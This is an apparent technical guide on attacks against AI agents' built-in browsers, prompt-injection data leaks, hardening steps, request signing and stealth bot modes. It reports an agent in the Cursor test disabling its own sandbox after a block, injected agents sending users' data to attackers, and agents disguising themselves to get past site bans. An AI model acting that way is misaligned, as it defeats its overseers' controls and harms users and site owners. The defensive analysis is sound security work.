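In October 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of five coding assistants. These browsers let an agent preview the app it is building or read documentation. The vendors had relaxed some of the usual browser restrictions to make this possible, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, gives the dates and the vendors' replies:

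| Tool | What could happen | Vendor's response | Status on 29–30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | A local page could read files anywhere on the disk | No reply to Forever; told The Register it was working on a fix | Not fixed |
| VS Code | The same | Microsoft declined the report | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Anthropic declined the report, but accepted a matching one from Noma Security, filed a day later | Unclear |
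| Cursor | A website could get the agent to run a command after the user pressed Enter | No reply to Forever | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could show a false address to the user and the agent | Fixed before Forever reported it | Fixed on 13 October |

The file-reading attack needed one click on a link to a page in a downloaded project, and the assistant supplied the link. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and access tokens, then sent them out.

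Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because users have to mark a project folder as trusted first. VS Code prevents code in an untrusted folder from running automatically, as Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains. The vendors have a point, since a trusted project can often run code through its build scripts anyway. But someone who opens a report to read it hasn't agreed to let it copy their keys. Forever's Gal Weizman told Help Net Security that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise.

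The Codex flaw also gets around a protection that OpenAI applies to commands. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, commands can read files across most of the machine by default, but they can't upload them because they have no network access. A page in the built-in browser could read files and upload them.

In the Cursor test, the sandbox blocked the command at first. The agent then turned the sandbox off and tried again, though the page contained no instruction to do so. An agent shouldn't be able to change the settings of its own sandbox.

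Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming findings, but there is good evidence that the problems were real: Cursor and GitHub fixed their flaws, and Anthropic accepted the matching report. The highlights of Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.146*, released on 11 November, list no fix for the file-reading flaw, though highlights often omit security fixes. Until a fix is confirmed, developers should open unfamiliar local pages in an ordinary browser.

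### Agents that carry data between sites

A patched browser on an empty machine can still leak what its user sees on other websites. The browser's same-origin policy stops one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but it doesn't cover an agent, which can read both sites and copy text from one to the other.

Trail of Bits used prompt injections to exploit this in several products it didn't name. In one test, a message on Instagram led the agent to send the names of the user's contacts to an outside address. In others, the agent leaked data from a service the user was logged in to, or silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven browsers with agents and found that four created ways around the same-origin policy. They demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in which one website stole information from another.

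As a quick remedy, Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. Its longer-term proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent's context, which is everything the model currently has in front of it:

| Sites whose content is in the context | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that site |
| Two or more | None |

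This would stop data from one site reaching another, but it would also prevent much of what people want agents to do. An agent that had compared fares on two airlines' websites couldn't go back to either to book. Separating contexts would help too, if the builder passed on only the price and flight number.

A list of approved websites is a weaker protection. Trail of Bits got data past such lists by hiding it in lookups of invented subdomains and in Google searches.

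### What to fix first

The first steps below are usually the quickest and close the best-known routes. The later ones limit the damage when something still gets through.

1. **Patch quickly.** Builders should update the browser within days of a security release and restart long-running sessions. To verify this, they can record the full version from every type of host each day and set an alert for any that falls behind.

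2. **Keep the browser's sandbox on.** Playwright has long started Chromium without it unless the developer sets `chromiumSandbox`, and many container guides also turn it off. On Linux, `chrome://sandbox` shows whether it is working. The page `chrome://version` lists the launch settings, which shouldn't include `--no-sandbox`.

3. **Block internal addresses.** The block should apply to the actual IP address at the moment of connection, because an approved site can redirect the agent to a private address, as ClawdDesk, an agent product, warns in its documentation. The domain lists that GitHub (2026) describes for agents in VS Code are a useful second layer. A filtering proxy alone isn't enough, since Chrome by default bypasses its proxy for the local machine and for the cloud credential address. To test the block, the builder can run a harmless server on an internal address and try to reach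 it by direct navigation, from a page script and through a redirect. The server's log should stay empty. Connections within one machine never reach an outside firewall, so the builder should also list the machine's open ports and close any the agent doesn't need.

4. **Use disposable browsers.** Each task should start with a new profile, which the service deletes afterwards. Ukani and colleagues tested for leftovers by saving a cookie and other stored data, loading an image and visiting a link in one session, then looking for traces of them in the next. They repeated the check an hour later because Project Mariner took time to save its profile. The cost is that users have to log in again.

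5. **Separate customers.** Chrome can open several "browser contexts" with separate cookies inside one browser, but *When your user is an AI agent* warns that they aren't a security boundary, because any program connected through CDP can reach all of them. Each customer needs at least a separate browser process and data directory, and preferably a separate virtual machine. To check, the builder can run two test customers at once and list every tab that one customer's automation layer can see. None should belong to the other.

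6. **Keep secrets off the browser's machine.** A separate service can hold API keys and add them to requests after they leave the machine. Builders can search the host's files and environment variables for keys, then leave a fake one that triggers an alert if anyone uses it. This step matters most when no patch is available, as with Codex and VS Code in October. A local agent can't follow it completely, because its user's computer is full of private files, so the closest substitute is a separate user account or virtual machine for the agent.

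## Choose between signed identity, an ordinary browser and disguise

After removing accidental exposures, a builder still has to decide what the agent should deliberately disclose to websites. With signed identity, the agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that any site can check which operator sent them. With an ordinary browser, the agent neither identifies itself nor alters anything, so the site sees the real browser version, host attributes and pattern of clicks. With disguise, the builder changes some of these details to make the visit look like a person's.

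A builder can combine a signature with an ordinary browser. The signature has its own headers, so the User-Agent can still identify the browser as Chrome, which some sites rely on to display a page properly. Adding a signature to a disguised browser makes no sense, because the signature reveals what the disguise is meant to hide.

All three policies leave most of the exposures described in earlier sections in place. Signing attaches the operator's name to them. Disguise can add contradictions, which give a site owner who notices them evidence that the operator meant to mislead.

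### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is the proposed standard for signing. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) explains how it works. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a small file on its own website, at the fixed path `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. Each key has an ID computed from the key itself.
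3. For each request, the agent's software chooses which parts to protect, writes their values out in a fixed format and signs the resulting text. These parts must include the site's name or the full address of the page, along with the web address that identifies the operator.
4. The software adds the time of signing and an expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
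5. The site fetches the operator's key file, finds the key with the matching ID, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature against it.

A signed request from an imaginary travel agent might look like this, with the long header split across several lines:

```
GET /flights/paris-rome HTTP/1.1
Host: travel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
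    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="poqkLGiymh_W0uP6PZFw-dvez3QJT5SolqXBCW38r0U";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:dGhpcyBpcyBub3QgYSByZWFsIHNpZ25hdHVyZQ==:
```

`Signature-Agent` identifies the operator. `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature protects: the method (GET), the site's name, the path and the operator's address. The signature is valid for 60 seconds from noon UTC on 1 December 2026. The signature value shown here is a placeholder, and the key ID belongs to a public test key that sites should reject in real use.

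The check fails if someone changes a protected part of the request in transit or if the expiry time has passed. If the site can't download the key file, it should treat the request as unverified rather than forged, because the operator's server may simply be down. Sites keep a copy of the file so they don't have to fetch it for every request. A content delivery network can also do the checking. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* describes a service that lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified bot, so a valid signature doesn't guarantee entry.

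Builders should sign more than the site's name, which is the minimum. If a signature covers only the name, anyone who obtains it can reuse it for any page or action on that site until it expires. Signing the request's method and path as well prevents most of this reuse, but still leaves out the contents of a form. An agent that books or pays should therefore also send and sign a hash of the form's contents.

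The standard has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove it from the key file, but a site may keep accepting it until its stored copy of the file expires. In one of the draft's examples, that takes up to a day.

### Where the standard stands

Web Bot Auth is usable but unfinished. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has adopted the draft. The 1 September 2026 version expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. The group had planned to send its signing standard for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*.

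The format of `Signature-Agent` has also changed. In the requests Castle recorded from OpenAI's agent, it held only a quoted web address. The current draft requires a label before the address, like `sig1=` in the example above. Sites may still accept the old form, but requests based on an old example won't meet the current draft.

The group is also discussing a different approach, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let a site admit wanted bots and limit how much they do without tying a request to a particular sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). An anonymous system would suit operators whose agents need access but who have no reason to identify themselves to every site.

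### Which agents sign

Adoption is patchy, and a product's name isn't enough to tell whether it signs.

| Agent or service | Evidence on signing |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Signed its requests in tests by Castle and by Fayolle and colleagues |
| Google-Agent | Signs some requests |
| Browserbase, Anchor Browser | Joined Cloudflare's programme for signed agents in August 2025 |
| Amazon's AgentCore browser | Has offered signing since late 2025 |
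| Manus | Identifies itself to Cloudflare, but perhaps not with a signature |
| Atlas, Browser Use, Comet, Skyvern | Did not take part, according to Wang and colleagues |

The first row describes a product OpenAI has withdrawn, so OpenAI's current cloud browser may behave differently. Castle's Browserbase session was unsigned, but Castle probably ran it before Browserbase joined the programme.

Google is experimenting with signing agent requests. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some of the traffic from participating agents. Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, reverse DNS (which looks up the name attached to an address) and User-Agent strings.

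A "recognised" agent doesn't necessarily sign its requests. Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* covers a detection service whose partners include OpenAI, AgentCore, Browserbase, Manus and Anchor Browser. Fingerprint claims to detect authorised agents with 100% certainty, but it isn't clear from the announcement whether every partner signs. Even a valid signature identifies only the key and doesn't prove that a user authorised the visit.

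Builders can check whether their own agent signs its requests by sending it to their test site and looking for the three headers. They should have it load several pages, because an agent may sign some requests and not others.

### What signing prevents

The main benefit of signed identity is protection against impostors. Any program can put "Perplexity" in its User-Agent, but only someone with Perplexity's private key can sign requests as Perplexity.

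Some bots falsely use an AI agent's name while looking for keys, configuration files and admin pages. Cequence, which sells protection against bots, tracked these visits in traffic to its customers between 16 May and 15 November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to about 1,450 a day at the peak in mid-October. Cequence blocked 37,917 such visits in all.

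Of the visits made under the name of Perplexity's agents, 63% were attempts to find secrets. Cequence warns that this doesn't implicate Perplexity, since any bot can use the name. But a site owner who sees only the name could easily block the real agents because of what impostors did.

A trusted name is also becoming more useful to criminals, because agents increasingly log in, book and buy. Cequence found that such actions rose from 1.4% of established agents' visits in May to 13% in November. Much of that increase came from a 73% fall in visits that only read pages. Visits that took an action grew by 240%, which would have raised their share to only about 5% if reading had stayed level.

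Signing fully protects an operator's name only if the real agent signs every request, because a site can then reject any unsigned visitor that uses the name. Google signs only some requests, so a site that rejected unsigned visitors using Google's name would also turn away real Google agents.

### What signing leaves open

Signing is voluntary, so it doesn't help a site recognise an agent whose operator doesn't want to be identified. A missing signature doesn't show that a request came from an agent either, because nearly all requests from people lack one. A dishonest operator can also sign requests by registering a new domain and publishing a key, then abandon both when sites start to block them.

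Every site that receives a signed request learns the operator's name. If a company runs its agent in a rented browser, the agent and the browser provider can each sign the same request, and the site then learns both names. Operators should use one key for the whole service, because a separate key for each customer would let sites track each customer across the web.

Signing could also make cloaking easier. An attacker can identify agents by the `Signature-Agent` header instead of guessing, without even verifying the signature. Meunier and Major list serving different content to bots as one use of the protocol. An honest site might use it to serve a simpler page without advertising.

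How much a signature helps an attacker depends on the agent. ChatGPT Agent's handshake, screen size and core count already identified it, so its signature added little. An agent running in the user's own Chrome is much harder to recognise, and a signature would identify it on the first request.

Signing is also difficult for local agents. If the vendor puts one private key in every copy of an extension, someone will extract it and use it to impersonate the vendor. If each copy has its own key, every site can use that key to track the user. The vendor could keep the key on its server and sign each request there, but it could then see which sites the user visits. Until a standard solves this, signing suits cloud agents much better.

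A signature also doesn't show which customer sent the agent. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses Ezra to guess passwords at a bank, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes to fix this with Trusted Agent Delegation, a joint effort with Tools for Humanity, which sells proof that a user is a real person. It includes a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. If a user had the same code everywhere, sites could link that user's visits, which shared cloud browsers now make difficult.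 A different code for each site would avoid this and still let the bank ban one client.

### What stealth modes achieved

Fayolle and colleagues tested Crawl4AI and Browser Use with and without their stealth modes on nine protected sites. All the versions in the table below ignored robots.txt and got past a User-Agent filter and a computing puzzle. None got past the Prosopo CAPTCHA or a site that combined it with other open-source defences. Their results differed on the other four sites:

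| Defence | Crawl4AI | Crawl4AI, stealth | Crawl4AI, "undetected" | Browser Use cloud | Browser Use cloud, stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | Let in | Stopped | Stopped | Let in | Stopped |
| Turnstile | Let in | Stopped | Let in | Let in | Let in |
| Cloudflare bot blocking | Stopped | Let in | Let in | Let in | Stopped |
| Cloudflare's tools with simple filters | Stopped | Stopped | Let in | Depended on the model | Stopped |
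| **Sites entered, out of nine** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **6 or 7** | **4** |

Two of the three stealth settings did worse than the ordinary version and the third did better, but the differences are small. Changing only the model that drove Browser Use's cloud version changed the outcome on one site, so a one-site difference between two modes may mean little.

The two products also failed for different reasons. Crawl4AI's stealth mode created contradictions, because an override that changes a value in one place can leave the original in another. Request headers in stealth mode also varied in ways they hadn't in ordinary mode.

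Browser Use's stealth mode had nearly the same browser attributes as the ordinary cloud version, so it seems to have failed because its data-centre IP addresses had a poor reputation.

ChatGPT Agent, which signed its requests to identify its operator, got into seven of the nine sites, more than any of the stealth modes. The paper doesn't report which defences checked the signature, so this doesn't prove that signing helped.

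*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found, however, that an agent with a coordinated disguise could get past most of the defences tested. Builders still have to weigh the work of keeping the disguise consistent through every browser update, and what happens if a site's owner discovers it.

### The dispute over undeclared agents

Site owners and agent companies disagree about whether an agent that acts for a user has to declare itself. Perplexity has been at the centre of two such disputes.

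In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading sites' bans on bots. Cloudflare had set up new, unadvertised websites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, then asked Perplexity's assistant about them, and the answers included details from the pages. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, Perplexity switched to a browser that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used changing IP addresses. It estimated this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

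Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches pages to answer users' questions, which it considers different from crawling the web to build a collection. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' Browserbase traffic for Perplexity's, and that it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

The second point, if correct, undermines Cloudflare's estimate of the volume, but it doesn't explain how Perplexity's assistant could describe pages that its bots were barred from reading. Cloudflare reported that ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions, so a large assistant can evidently respect them. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells bot protection and a way to charge crawlers.

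The other dispute is more directly about browser agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity over the Comet browser, which can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon's core complaint, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), is that Comet presents itself as ordinary Chrome. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity had released an update to get past a block on Comet. Perplexity answered that a user's agent should have the same rights as the user, and accused Amazon of trying to keep customers looking at its ads.

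In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that barred Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed in arguing that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Later that month, an appeals court put the order on hold. Neither step decided the case, so builders should check for later rulings before relying on either side's position.

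American law gives builders some guidance but no clear rule. Srinivasan reads the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* to mean that liability under the main computer-crime statute depends on getting past a technical barrier rather than breaking written terms. The court asked whether the "gates" to a system were up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether a contract or policy could count as a gate.

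The older case *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is closer to Amazon's. Users had let a company into their Facebook accounts, but the appeals court held that their permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. By that reasoning, an undeclared agent in an ordinary browser carries more legal risk after a site objects than before, and altering the agent to get past a block carries even more.

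Apart from these cases, site owners have a fair ethical claim to know whom to contact if an agent overloads a server or makes a disputed purchase. Customers also seem to want the agent's company to answer for its mistakes. Biometric Update reports that the fraud-prevention company SEON polled 2,026 American adults in November 2026, and 65% said they would hold the agent's company responsible for fraud.

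Agent companies reasonably fear that sites will block agents that disclose what they are. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free AI controls, the controls fully blocked only Manus, which identifies itself. A shop could also use disclosure to block agents that compare its prices with a competitor's. People don't normally have to tell a site which password manager or screen reader they use, and an agent that fills in one form for its user can serve much the same purpose.

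That comparison holds best for a local agent that does what its user could do by hand, at about the same scale. It is weaker for a cloud service that sends thousands of customers' requests from the same machines, because the service creates a burden that no single customer would. The comparison also doesn't justify giving the site false information, such as an invented screen size or referring page. Keeping Chrome's normal User-Agent is different, because that is the browser's own description of itself.

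Sites can protect themselves from the worst outcomes without knowing who is clicking. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that an agent in a customer's browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. It recommends limiting the action itself, with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation before anything important, a receipt and a way to undo the action. These measures would also help if a person's account had been stolen, so they are a better use of effort than trying to detect every local agent.

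### Choose by deployment

The right policy depends mainly on where the agent runs and for whom:

| Deployment | Policy | What it exposes | Precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Sign every request, from an ordinary browser | The operator's name, on every site | Use one key for all customers; publish a contact for complaints; protect the agent from planted instructions |
| Local assistant | Use the user's ordinary browser, unaltered | The user's address and account, and traces of the agent | Ask the user before paying; stop if the site refuses agents |
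| Internal company tool | Use an agreed login or API where possible; sign on outside sites | The company's name, and what it is interested in | Get the supplier's permission; keep confidential research separate |
| Research crawler | Sign, and follow robots.txt | The institution and the project | Keep the request rate low; explain the study on a public page |

A cloud service loses little privacy by signing its requests, because sites can usually recognise the service anyway. Signing also removes one reason to rent residential proxies, since a signature is valid from any IP address.

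Deciding whether to sign requests is harder for internal tools. If a company's agent signs its requests while researching a firm the company may want to buy, the firm could discover that interest from its server logs. Leaving out the signature may not be enough, because the office's IP address might also identify the company. The company could instead get the pages from a data supplier that already has permission to collect them.

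Researchers studying how sites treat undeclared agents have to send some, so they can't be fully open with those sites. They can keep these visits few and harmless, have an ethics board review the plan, and include signed visits for comparison.

Before signing all of its agent's requests, an operator can test whether sites refuse the agent more often when it signs. It can run the same harmless tasks with and without a signature on a sample of the sites its customers use, leaving out any that have already refused the agent, and compare the refusal rates. If a site refuses only the signed version, the operator should ask the site's owner for access or tell the customer that the site doesn't accept the agent. Sending the unsigned version back would mean knowingly getting around a refusal, which is what Amazon accuses Perplexity of doing.
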